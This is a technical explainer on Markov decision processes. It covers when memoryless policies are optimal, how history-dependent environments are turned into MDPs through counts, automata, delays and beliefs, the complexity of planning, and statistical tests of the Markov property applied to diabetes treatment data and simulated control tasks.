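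Derman and Strauch, who were interested in constrained problems of this kind, point to examples where even a randomised policy falls short if it uses the state alone. In a simple case, an owner can keep a machine or sell it permanently, and wants the long-run probability of still having it to be exactly one half. If the owner sells with the same positive probability every day, the machine is certain to be sold eventually. If that probability is zero, the owner keeps it forever. The owner can meet the target by tossing a fair coin on day 1 to decide whether to sell and never selling afterwards, but this requires knowing which day it is.

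### When the total matters

Many goals do not break down into rewards for single steps. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep to obtain wool. It can be hard to tell from a single state or transition whether the agent has done so. The MineDojo project therefore trained a reward model that takes as input the last several video frames and a description of the goal.

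Even when each step's reward is simple, the agent may care about something other than the average total. Suppose the operator has two days left, a working machine, and a bonus that depends on reaching a total of 100, without discounting. Running the machine on both days adds 20 with probability 0.8. Maintaining it first and then running it adds 18.5 with probability 0.95. If the total so far is 82, the second plan is better because 18.5 is enough and more likely. If the total is 81, the second plan falls short, so the operator has to run the machine today. The best action therefore depends on the total so far, even though the state and the date are the same.

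The policy π′ cannot help here because it reproduces each day's probabilities separately, but the chance of reaching 100 depends on which days' rewards occur together.

The remedy is to include the running total in the state. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers this enlarged state for an agent whose goal depends on both the mean and the variance of its total reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns. It proves that, under certain conditions on the goal, for every history-based policy there is one that uses only the state and an extra quantity, the "stock", and is no worse from any starting point.

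### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, or on those and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer cannot always find a Markov reward that makes the desired behaviour optimal. One way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures such a task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and no other deterministic policy is.

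Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, each of the four moves is optimal in every square. An agent that moves left, up and left again is therefore also taking optimal actions, so the reward cannot exclude it.

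*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule behind this example. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only permitted actions, where the permitted actions are listed separately for each state. Separate lists cannot express "the same direction everywhere", because it links the choice in one state to the choice in another. A Markov reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, so is playing rock every time.

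To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that writes the requirements as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, then finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

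In one counterexample, the designer accepts a policy but rejects another that differs from it only in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this case and treats a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. These two policies produce the same outcomes, so on that reading nobody could prefer one to the other. The grid example is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on unreachable states.

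This is, however, a limit on rewards, not on memoryless policies. Each of the four acceptable policies is memoryless, and a designer who would accept any one of them can reward moving left. The problem arises when the reward has to permit all four and nothing else. If the state recorded the direction of the first move, the reward could penalise any later move in a different direction, which would solve the problem.

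### Exploring in a single run

Sometimes an agent has no reward yet and should just visit as much of its environment as possible. Its success is often measured by the *entropy* of its visits, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the states. Mutti and colleagues show that whether memory helps depends on whether one averages the visits over many runs before computing the entropy, or computes the entropy of each run and then averages.

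In one illustration, an agent starts in the middle between two rooms and has just enough time to explore each of them once. A memoryless policy has to use the same action probabilities every time the agent is in the middle, so it can do no better than choosing a room at random. Half of its runs then explore the same room twice. If we count only which room the agent explores, the visits even out over many runs, and their combined distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two rooms. But the entropy within each run averages only half a bit. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore both rooms and get 1 bit in every run.

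For the entropy of the average visits, the Derman-Strauch result guarantees that a policy using only the current state and the time can do as well as any history-dependent policy. For entropy within a run, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal, while policies without access to the history generally do worse. They compared the best policies of each kind in two three-state environments, over 9 and 10 steps, and the history-dependent policy had higher average entropy in both.

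Those tests are weaker evidence than they might seem, because their memoryless policies could not use the time. In the two-room example, a policy that could use the time would not need memory, because it could go left at the start and right at half-time. But Mutti and colleagues write that similar results hold for time-dependent policies when the environment is random. This makes sense, because an agent delayed by chance can't tell from the time which rooms it has already seen.

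Finding the best history-dependent policy for this goal is also *NP-hard*, which means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A short memory may be enough in practice. In one of the two test environments, a policy that remembers only the last two states is optimal, but in the other, any policy that remembers less than the full history does worse than the optimum.

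### Unknown transition probabilities

The Bellman equation contains $P$, so solving it requires knowing $P$. An agent that does not know $P$ has to learn from experience, which requires keeping some record of what happened.

Foster and Rakhlin describe an environment like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, and the agent is rewarded only if it gets every step right. An agent that picks at random succeeds about once in $2^H$ episodes, which for 20 steps is roughly once in a million. An agent that remembers which actions ended earlier episodes fails at most 20 times before it succeeds, because each failure reveals the right action for one more step. An agent needs memory to find the optimal policy this quickly, although the policy itself is memoryless.

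In Foster and Rakhlin's general setting, too, the agent's policy within each episode uses only the state and the step number. The agent uses its memory between episodes, when it picks the next policy based on everything it has observed so far.

A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* includes this learning in the model. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the possible transition functions, called its *belief*, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The new state is the pair of the environment's state and the belief. This pair is memoryless. The current pair and the action determine how likely each next environment state is, and together with the next state that occurs, they determine the new belief. The best policy can ignore the rest of the history because the belief already contains everything useful in it.

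Suppose the operator has a broken machine and does not know whether repairs succeed with probability 0.6 or 0.1. The two are equally likely at first, and everything else is as before, with γ = 0.5. If the operator knew the probability, it would be best to repair every time at 0.6 and to abandon the machine at 0.1.

| Failed repairs so far | Belief in 0.6 | Chance that the next repair works | Best action |
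|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Repair |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | Repair |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | Abandon |

Another repair attempt costs 2 today. If it works, the operator has a working machine tomorrow, with a discounted value of a little over 8, so the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is at least roughly 0.24. The first two attempts meet this threshold and the third does not. An operator who saw only that the machine was broken could not tell the mornings of these attempts apart and would have to treat them all alike.

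Here the agent can work out its belief from the number of failed repairs alone. With many states and actions, the agent needs counts for every transition, and the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly is rarely practical.

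## Environments that depend on history, and how to turn them into MDPs

The Bellman equation and its memoryless optimal policies require an environment that responds only to the last observation and action. Many environments also respond to earlier observations and actions, but a modeller can often still get an MDP by defining the state differently.

Consider a machine that breaks on the third run in a row without maintenance. Its operator sees only whether it is working (W) or broken (B). Nothing about it is random. A day of maintenance always makes it as good as new, even if it was broken, and a broken machine stays broken if the operator tries to run it. Here are two possible traces for a new machine:

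- (W, run)
- (W, run), (W, run), (W, run)

Both traces end with the pair (W, run), but the machine works the next morning after the first and is broken after the second, so the environment is history-dependent.

Someone who ignored this and estimated P from the machine's records would get a number that depends on how the operator chooses between running and maintenance. If the operator always runs a working machine, one in three (W, run) days ends in a breakdown. If the operator tosses a coin each morning to decide between running and maintaining it, the share is one in seven. If the operator does maintenance after every second run, the machine never breaks down.

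The remedy is to count the runs since the last maintenance. This gives four states, and the table shows where each action leads.

| State | Run | Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Working, 0 runs | Working, 1 run | Working, 0 runs |
| Working, 1 run | Working, 2 runs | Working, 0 runs |
| Working, 2 runs | Broken | Working, 0 runs |
| Broken | Broken | Working, 0 runs |

The environment is now memoryless, and the operator needs no new sensor because the trace already contains the count.

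Suppose running a working machine earns 10, even on the day it breaks, maintaining a working machine earns nothing, and a repair costs 20. An operator who uses the count runs the machine twice and then maintains it, which earns 20 every three days, or 6.67 a day. An operator who sees only W or B and always runs a working machine earns 2.50 a day. The best policy that uses only W or B runs a working machine with probability about 0.6 and earns 3.42 a day, roughly half as much as the operator who uses the count.

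### What a state has to do

The count is a function of the past. Let φ ("phi") be any function that takes the trace and the current observation and returns a state:

$$\phi: (O \times A)^* \times O \to S$$

Hutter calls φ a feature map. The states form an MDP if, whenever φ returns the same state for two pasts, each action has the same probabilities for the next state, and for the reward, after both pasts. For the machine, the map that returns the count satisfies this condition, but the map that returns only W or B does not.

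The condition concerns the next *state*, not the next observation, so a map can discard anything in the observations that does not help predict later states or rewards. For example, if the operator also sees the weather, and the weather does not affect the machine, φ can leave it out.

### Keeping the last few steps

The most obvious map returns the current observation together with the last $k$ observation-action pairs. For the machine, $k = 2$ is enough, because a working machine is about to break if and only if the last two actions were both runs. This approach also works for the robot on its track, because two consecutive locations give its velocity. Hutter notes that the last two observations are essentially enough for classical physics.

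The number of possible states is $|O|^{k+1} \cdot |A|^k$, where the vertical bars stand for the size of a set. For the machine, this gives 32 combinations, compared with 4 states for the count, although many of the 32, such as a broken machine right after maintenance, never occur. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are 16,000 combinations for $k = 2$ and 640,000 for $k = 3$, and every further step multiplies the number by 40. A modeller therefore wants the smallest $k$ that works, and finding it from data requires statistical tests.

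Sometimes the last $k$ steps are not enough to predict what happens next, however large $k$ is. Suppose the operator can also leave the machine idle for a day, which does not change its wear, and the machine breaks on the third run since its last maintenance even if there are idle days in between. One machine has run twice and another has never run, and both then stand idle for a year. For any $k$ up to 365, the last $k$ steps of the two traces are the same, but the next run breaks only the first machine. The same example works for any larger $k$ if the idle period is longer.

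### Adding a finite automaton

The count still works for the machine with idle days, because an idle day leaves it unchanged. The count is an example of a *finite automaton*, a device with finitely many memory values and a fixed rule for updating the value at each step. The new state is the pair of the current observation and the memory value, so the number of states is at most $|O|$ times the number of memory values. For the machine, the memory values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which allows 8 pairs, but only 4 occur because the machine is broken exactly when the count is 3.

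In a *regular decision process*, a finite automaton summarises everything in the past that affects the next observation and reward. The name comes from regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. A *reward machine* uses an automaton only for the reward, and the environment's transitions may be memoryless. In the earlier grid example, where the reward had to depend on the direction of the first move, a reward machine needs five memory values, one for "no move yet" and one for each direction.

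An automaton usually adds far fewer states than a window of recent steps, but someone has to design or learn it. When several separate automata are needed, their numbers of states multiply. If a machine has ten parts and each needs its own count from 0 to 2, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of counts.

Some environments depend on history in a way that no finite automaton can track. Suppose a machine needs one day of maintenance for every day it has run since it was last as good as new. The number of maintenance days has no upper limit, so no finite set of memory values can represent it. The modeller can still make the environment memoryless by using this number as the state, but the resulting MDP has infinitely many states, so results for finite MDPs do not apply directly.

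### Adding pending actions

A different kind of history dependence arises when observations reach the agent late. Cano Córdoba considers an agent that receives each observation δ steps after the environment produces it. He describes this delay as a common problem in control systems whose parts run asynchronously. At first the agent knows only its own actions. After δ steps the first observation arrives, and from then on the agent knows the whole trace except for the last δ observations.

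He also gives an equivalent description, in which the agent has the full trace but its policy must choose actions with the same probabilities whatever the last δ observations were. This treats the delay as a restriction on policies and leaves the environment's T unchanged, which is convenient for his work on shields.

When observations arrive late, the latest one is not enough to serve as the state. Suppose the operator of the earlier machine sees its condition a day late, and learns today that it was working yesterday. The machine is working now with probability 0.8 if the operator ran it yesterday and 0.95 if the operator maintained it, so the state has to include yesterday's action.

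In general, the state consists of the latest observation the agent has received and the δ actions whose effects it has not yet seen. At each step, a new observation arrives, the oldest pending action drops out and the newest is added. If the environment is memoryless apart from the delay, this new state makes it fully memoryless. The number of states grows by a factor of $|A|^\delta$. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions grows to 10,240 states with a delay of 5 steps, and to more than 10 million with a delay of 10.

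### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the environment's state evolves as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent sees only an observation $o$, which has probability $Z(o \mid s)$ when the hidden state is $s$. The agent may therefore never learn what state the environment was in, whereas with a delay it eventually does.

Suppose a part in a machine is either worn or sound, and the operator considers both equally likely. On any given morning, a worn part makes a warning noise with probability 0.8, and a sound part makes one with probability 0.1. This morning the operator hears the noise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the part is worn is now

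$$P(\text{worn} \mid \text{noise}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.89$$

If the morning had been quiet, the probability would have fallen to 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18.

The noises themselves are history-dependent. If the part's condition never changes, the chance of a noise tomorrow is 0.72 after one noisy morning and 0.79 after two. Both traces end with a noise and can end with the same action, but the second gives more evidence that the part is worn.

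The agent's *belief*, its probability distribution over the hidden states, takes all of this evidence into account. After action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a) \, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each hidden state after the action, and the factor in front of it adjusts that prediction for the new observation. Dividing by the denominator, which is the probability of that observation, makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1. If a sound part wears out with probability 0.1 during a day of running, the operator's belief that the part is worn rises from 0.89 to 0.90 by the next morning, before any new evidence. A quiet morning then lowers it to 0.67.

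Beliefs are memoryless for the same reason as the states of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities rather than the current state. Beliefs can therefore serve as the states of an MDP, with the expected reward averaged over the hidden states. In both models, the best policy may include actions that are useful only for the information they provide, such as paying for an inspection.

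There are infinitely many possible beliefs, because even with two hidden states the probability of "worn" can be any number between 0 and 1. Rounding it to the nearest hundredth leaves 101 beliefs, but with ten hidden states the same precision leaves more than 4 trillion. Rounding also makes the process only approximately memoryless.

The agent also needs $P$ and $Z$ to update its belief. In 2009, Hutter described learning a POMDP as an open problem and proposed feature maps as a way around it. With a feature map, the agent can learn how the states follow one another without a full model of its observations.

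### The whole history as the state

The map that returns the entire past unchanged works for every environment. No two different pasts share a state, so the condition on φ always holds. A language model's writing can be treated as an MDP in this way, with the text written so far as the state.

If the state is the whole history, no state recurs within a run, so we can't estimate probabilities by counting repeated cases. Histories can recur across runs if the task restarts every few steps, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that repeats soon become rare.

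The theorem about memoryless policies also becomes trivial. A policy that uses only the current state can now use the entire history, so requiring it to be memoryless does not restrict it.

The Bellman equation still holds for whole histories but is much less useful. For a machine with two states, it gives two solvable equations in two unknown values. Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that, with whole histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left-hand side. Each equation therefore introduces new unknowns, and the equations for those introduce still more.

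### Choosing a map from experience

Many maps keep more than the latest observation but less than the whole history, and traditionally a designer picks one by hand. Hutter's 2009 paper proposes automating the choice. For each candidate map φ, the agent converts its experience into a sequence of states, actions and rewards. It then computes how many bits it would need to encode the states and rewards if they came from an MDP, and favours the map that needs the fewest.

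The calculation groups the steps by state and action. If a group has $n$ outcomes and each could take $m$ values, the number of bits is about

$$nH + \frac{m-1}{2} \log_2 n$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. The second term is the code length needed to record the frequencies. The first term increases when the map has too few states to predict the outcomes well, and the second increases with the number of states because there are more frequencies to record.

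Suppose the operator of the counting machine tosses a coin each morning that it works and repairs it whenever it is broken. Over 1,000 days, recording the states takes about 288 bits if they are just W and B. Nearly all of these bits record which of some 467 runs broke the machine. The four-state count takes about 73 bits, all of them for frequencies, because its transitions are certain. After only 100 days, however, the two-state record is slightly shorter, at about 35 bits to 38, so the agent needs more data before the extra states shorten the record.

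These figures leave out the rewards, which both maps predict perfectly here. In general, the record has to include the rewards. Otherwise a map that returned the same state every time would always score best, because its next state is certain.

### Merging pasts that have the same value

Hutter's 2009 criterion favours maps that produce an MDP. His 2014 paper shows that an agent can sometimes find a near-optimal policy with a map that does not produce even an approximate MDP.

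The paper first confirms that when φ does produce an MDP, the optimal values and actions of the small MDP are also optimal in the original environment. The proof resembles the argument that value iteration converges. It shows that the largest gap between the two sets of values is at most γ times itself, so the gap must be zero.

If φ does not produce an MDP, we can still construct one from it by averaging. For each past that φ maps to state $s$, there is a probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The constructed MDP's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$ is the average of these probabilities, with any fixed set of weights. The resulting MDP doesn't describe the real process accurately, but it can be solved in the usual way, and the agent can follow its optimal policy in the real environment.

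The main theorem gives a condition under which this policy is good. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ after the past $h$ and then acts optimally. Suppose that whenever φ merges two pasts, their values of $Q^*$ differ by at most ε ("epsilon") for every action. Then the policy's expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

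If ε is zero, the policy is exactly optimal. Merged histories can lead to completely different states, as long as each action has about the same value after all of them.

Hutter illustrates this with an environment that has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a map that keeps only the second digit. The discount factor is γ = 0.5. State 00 gives a reward of 1/6 and then leads to a state ending in 0 or in 1 with equal probability. State 10 gives no reward and always leads to a state ending in 1. The map merges 00 and 10 even though the probabilities of the next merged state differ between them, so the result is far from an MDP.

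However, every state ending in 0 is worth 2/3 and every state ending in 1 is worth 4/3. State 00 is worth 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3, because the next state is worth 1 on average, and state 10 is worth 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3. The higher reward in 00 exactly offsets the lower average value of its next state. Any weighted average of the two states therefore gives the right value.

The map that returns only W or B for the counting machine does not meet the condition, because running the machine is worth much more just after maintenance than after two runs.

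It is not enough for the merged pasts to have the same best action, as another of Hutter's examples shows. The example has two states and two actions, and the agent maximizes only the immediate reward.

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better in both states. Merging the two states gives each action a single reward, averaged over the states according to how often the process visits them when the agent always takes that action. For α, all the weight is on state 0, so its average reward is 1/6. For β, the weight is evenly split, so its average is 1/4. β is therefore the better action in the merged MDP, but only because its average includes the more rewarding state 1.

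Hutter proves that the averaged MDP gives the right policy if the merged pasts have the same best action and exactly the same optimal value. If the optimal values are only approximately equal, the MDP's values are still approximately right, but he leaves open whether the MDP's policy is near-optimal.

The condition on $Q^*$ also limits how many states are necessary. Round the optimal value of every action to a grid, and merge all pasts whose rounded values agree. For rewards between 0 and 1, this produces a policy within ε′ of the optimum with at most

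$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

states. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, the limit is 9 million. This is a lot, and it grows exponentially with the number of actions. What is surprising is that it does not depend on the environment at all. It is the same for an environment with a billion possible observations, or one that responds to events from years ago.

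Hutter acknowledges that constructing this map requires knowing $Q^*$, which already gives the best action. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for guiding a search, since an agent that compares many candidate maps does not have to reject one merely because its states fail to form an MDP.

Learning the averaged MDP is comparatively easy once the agent has a map. It can count transitions between states as usual, and under fairly weak conditions the frequencies converge to the averaged probabilities. Hutter suggests this may explain why learning algorithms designed for MDPs often work in environments that are not MDPs, though he says this needs further investigation.

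Judging whether the map is good is harder. Even a map with a single state gives an MDP whose Bellman equation has an exact solution, so solving that MDP doesn't show what the map has lost. Hutter proposes comparing each map with a more detailed one. If merging some of the detailed map's states leaves its optimal values and actions unchanged, the agent can use the coarser map. He sketches how this might work with limited data, but leaves an algorithm with guarantees to future work.

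### How hard the resulting problems are

Computing the best policy can take far too long, even with a complete description of the environment. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies the problem by what the agent can observe.

Known methods solve a finite MDP in time polynomial in the size of its description, which lists every state. The problem is *P-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel would probably not speed it up dramatically. The polynomial bound is less helpful for an MDP built by one of the constructions above. If the state contains the last $k$ steps, the number of states grows exponentially with $k$, and so does the running time.

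For a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and it is probably harder than NP-complete problems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even after unlimited preparation, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

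Surprisingly, the problem is easier, though still NP-complete, if the agent observes nothing. Its plan is then a list of actions, one for each step, and the expected reward of a given list is easy to compute. An agent that does observe needs a policy with an action for every sequence of observations that might occur.

One response is to consider only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this moves the problem into a class between NP and PSPACE. It is still hard to find the best small policy, or even to compute the expected reward of a given one.

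Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem may have no general solution method. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that it is *undecidable* whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP, however much time and memory it has. Their proof starts from a known undecidable problem about finite automata that move at random, which is whether some input string leads the automaton to accept with a probability above a threshold. If each letter is an action, finding such a string amounts to finding a plan.

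The result covers discounted rewards, undiscounted totals and long-run averages, and Madani and colleagues extend it to approximation problems. With discounting, however, an algorithm can still compute the optimal value to within any fixed error, because rewards in the distant future add little to the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to the return, so solving the 44-step problem gives the optimal value to within 0.1. But no algorithm can always decide whether the exact value lies above the threshold, since the value may be arbitrarily close to it.

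Even the 44-step problem can be impractical to solve. With only two possible observations at each step, a policy that depends on the full observation history has to cover about 35 trillion sequences.

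## Testing whether observations are memoryless

To choose a state, a modeller has to know how much of the past matters. When nobody knows this in advance, recorded data can help, because memorylessness is a claim about prediction. In statistical terms, the next observation is *conditionally independent* of the earlier history given the present observation and action, which means that the earlier history adds nothing to the forecast:

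$$O_{t+1} \perp (O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) \mid (O_t, A_t)$$

The counting machine breaks on its third run in a row. In 1,000 days, its coin-tossing operator runs it about 467 times. About 200 of these runs come the day after another run, and about 67 of those break the machine. The other 267 or so come the day after maintenance, and none of them breaks it. The present pair is (W, run) in every case, so the past helps to predict a breakdown.

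In a random environment, the two groups can also differ by chance. If every run had a 0.2 chance of breaking the machine, the breakdown rates in groups of 200 and 267 would differ by 6 percentage points or more about one time in nine. A statistical test therefore starts from a *null hypothesis*, which here is that the environment is memoryless. It computes a *p-value*, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a *significance level* chosen beforehand, often 0.05. At the 0.05 level, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time.

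Counting works only if the same pair recurs often. A patient's exact blood glucose, food intake and exercise in one hour may never repeat, so a test for such data has to use learned predictions instead.

### The forward-backward test

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, make two predictions from each present pair. A *forward learner* predicts the next observation, and a *backward learner* reconstructs the previous observation and action. Each prediction leaves an error, which is the part that the present does not explain. The test multiplies the two errors and averages the products over the data. In a memoryless environment the average should be close to zero:

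$$E\Big[\big(g(O_{t+1}) - E[g(O_{t+1}) \mid O_t, A_t]\big)\big(h(O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) - E[h(O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) \mid O_t, A_t]\big)\Big] = 0$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are any functions that turn observations and actions into numbers. For the machine, let $g$ be 1 if it is broken tomorrow and $h$ be 1 if the operator ran it yesterday, with both 0 otherwise. On (W, run) days, the best forward prediction is 1/7 and the best backward prediction is 3/7. On these days, the machine is broken tomorrow only if the operator also ran it yesterday, so the average product is 1/7 − 1/7 × 3/7 = 4/49, or about 0.08.

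For $g$ and $h$, Shi and colleagues use sine and cosine waves of random frequency, which together can pick up any change in a distribution, not just in its average. They try 100 random pairs of waves and several gaps between past and future, take the largest result, and compare it with a threshold they obtain by simulation.

If the test used only a forward learner, that learner's mistakes could push the average away from zero even in a memoryless environment. With both learners, the average is zero under the null hypothesis if either one is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.1 produce a bias of about 0.01. Both learners are *random forests*, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The theory assumes that the agent followed a fixed policy that used only the current state,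 and that the environment's rule stayed the same over time.

The test did reasonably well on a standard POMDP in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors. In the version Shi and colleagues used, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7 each time it listens. The tiger never moves, so every earlier sound is further evidence of where it is, and no fixed number of recent sounds is enough. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected memorylessness in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings. Adding the tiger's true position to the observation makes the environment memoryless, and the rejection rate then fell to about 0.1.

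### Choosing how many steps to keep

An analyst can use the same test to choose how many recent steps to use for prediction. An environment has *order* $k$ if the last $k$ observation-action pairs, including the present one, are enough to predict the next observation. The analyst tests order 1, then order 2 and so on, and stops at the first order that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every order up to some large limit, Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment is a POMDP.

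They applied this to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each step is an hour. The observation consists of average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, the action is the insulin dose, and the reward penalises glucose outside the normal range. At a significance level of 0.01, the procedure stopped at order 4. For each order, they also learned a treatment policy from three patients' data and estimated its return on the other three, averaging over all 20 ways to split the group. The policy for order 4 had the highest estimated return.

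They then simulated patients whose glucose follows a fourth-order rule. The test rejected orders below 4 more often as the number of patients grew, and rejected orders 4 and above at about the chosen rate.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, later replaced the random forests with neural networks that learn whole distributions. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two tests on the diabetes data, with slightly different p-values from the 2020 paper:

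| Order | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, 2023 test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

Both tests select order 4 at a level of 0.05, but the choice is sensitive to the level. At 0.01, the 2023 test would stop at order 3 or earlier. At 0.10, the 2020 test would reject every order up to 9 and stop at 10. Returns are clearly higher with more than one hour of history, but they differ by only about 2 points between orders 4 and 8. They are also estimates from past records, since nobody treated patients with these policies.

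In *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024) independently analyzed an expanded version of the dataset, with 12 patients, and reached a different estimate, order 2. Their method compares all orders at once. They argue that testing one order after another cannot reliably find the true order even with unlimited data, because each test has a fixed chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

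They also ran the 2020 test on simulated environments of order 2. With three variables per observation, it chose the right order in about 99% of runs of their main example. With six variables, it chose order 1 in 91% of runs when there were six trajectories, and order 4 in 99% when there were twelve. Zhou and colleagues, who share an author with the 2020 paper, found that a version of the test adapted to time series without actions rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 93% of runs at a significance level of 0.05. So there is good evidence that one hour of history is too little for the diabetes data, but not that four hours is the right amount.

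### Measuring the size of a violation

With enough data, even a tiny dependence on the past produces a very small p-value, so p-values don't measure how much the past matters. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) proposes a score to measure this. The score uses PCMCI, a causal-discovery method that searches time series for direct links between variables at different delays. Mysore measured each link by its *partial correlation*, the linear association that remains after accounting for other variables.

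A link from the present to the next step has lag 1 and is compatible with memorylessness, so the score counts only significant links at lag 2 or more. It multiplies each link's strength by −ln(p-value) and by the lag minus 1, then divides the sum of these products by a constant that depends on the number of variables and lags. With four variables and lags up to 5, a single link at lag 3 with partial correlation 0.28 and p-value 0.001 gives 2 × 0.28 × 6.9 / 160, or about 0.024. Because the formula includes the p-value, the score still tends to rise with more data.

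Mysore tested the score on three simulated control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum and Acrobot (a two-jointed swinging arm). The score was near zero without interference. Removing the pole's angle or angular velocity from CartPole's observations raised the score and lowered the reward, while removing the cart's position made little difference. Adding independent random noise to the observations lowered the reward but often left the score near zero. This is partly a failure of the test, because earlier observations help to estimate the true state when observations are noisy.

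The partial correlations also capture only linear effects. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced them with a comparison of predictions:

1. A random forest predicts the next observation from the present observation and action.
2. Subtracting this prediction from the actual observation leaves a *residual*. Each prediction uses only trees that did not train on that step.
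3. Two *ridge regressions*, linear models that penalise large coefficients, try to predict the residual. One uses the present pair, and the other also uses the two pairs before it. Both train on the first 70% of the steps.
4. On the remaining 30%, the score is the fraction by which the past pairs reduce the mean squared error:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}}}$$

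For example, if the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as 0. The forest comes first because a curved but memoryless relationship could otherwise look like an effect of the past in a linear model.

### When the score falls instead of rising

Mysore tested this score on the three earlier tasks and three simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. He trained the policies with three learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and SAC. SAC cannot handle the actions in two of the tasks, which leaves 16 task-algorithm pairs. Running each pair at six noise levels, with ten random seeds per level, gives 960 runs.

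The noise carries over from step to step:

$$z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise with variance 1, and α ranges from 0 to 0.9. Mysore trained policies on clean observations, then added the noise to recorded trajectories and computed the score. The score rose with α in 7 of the 16 pairs, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. HalfCheetah had the strongest positive rank correlations between α and the score, from 0.66 to 0.78. Pendulum trained with PPO had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.76.

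Mysore's explanation is that the forest is too flexible. The present reading contains the present noise, which helps to predict the next noise, so the forest removes the pattern that the ridge regressions are supposed to find. He expects this mainly where observations have few variables and trajectories are very regular. But he did not vary the forest to check, and the number of variables is a poor predictor of the results. CartPole has only 4 variables but shows the expected rise. Walker2d has 17, as many as HalfCheetah, and its score rises with one algorithm, falls with another and shows no trend with the third.

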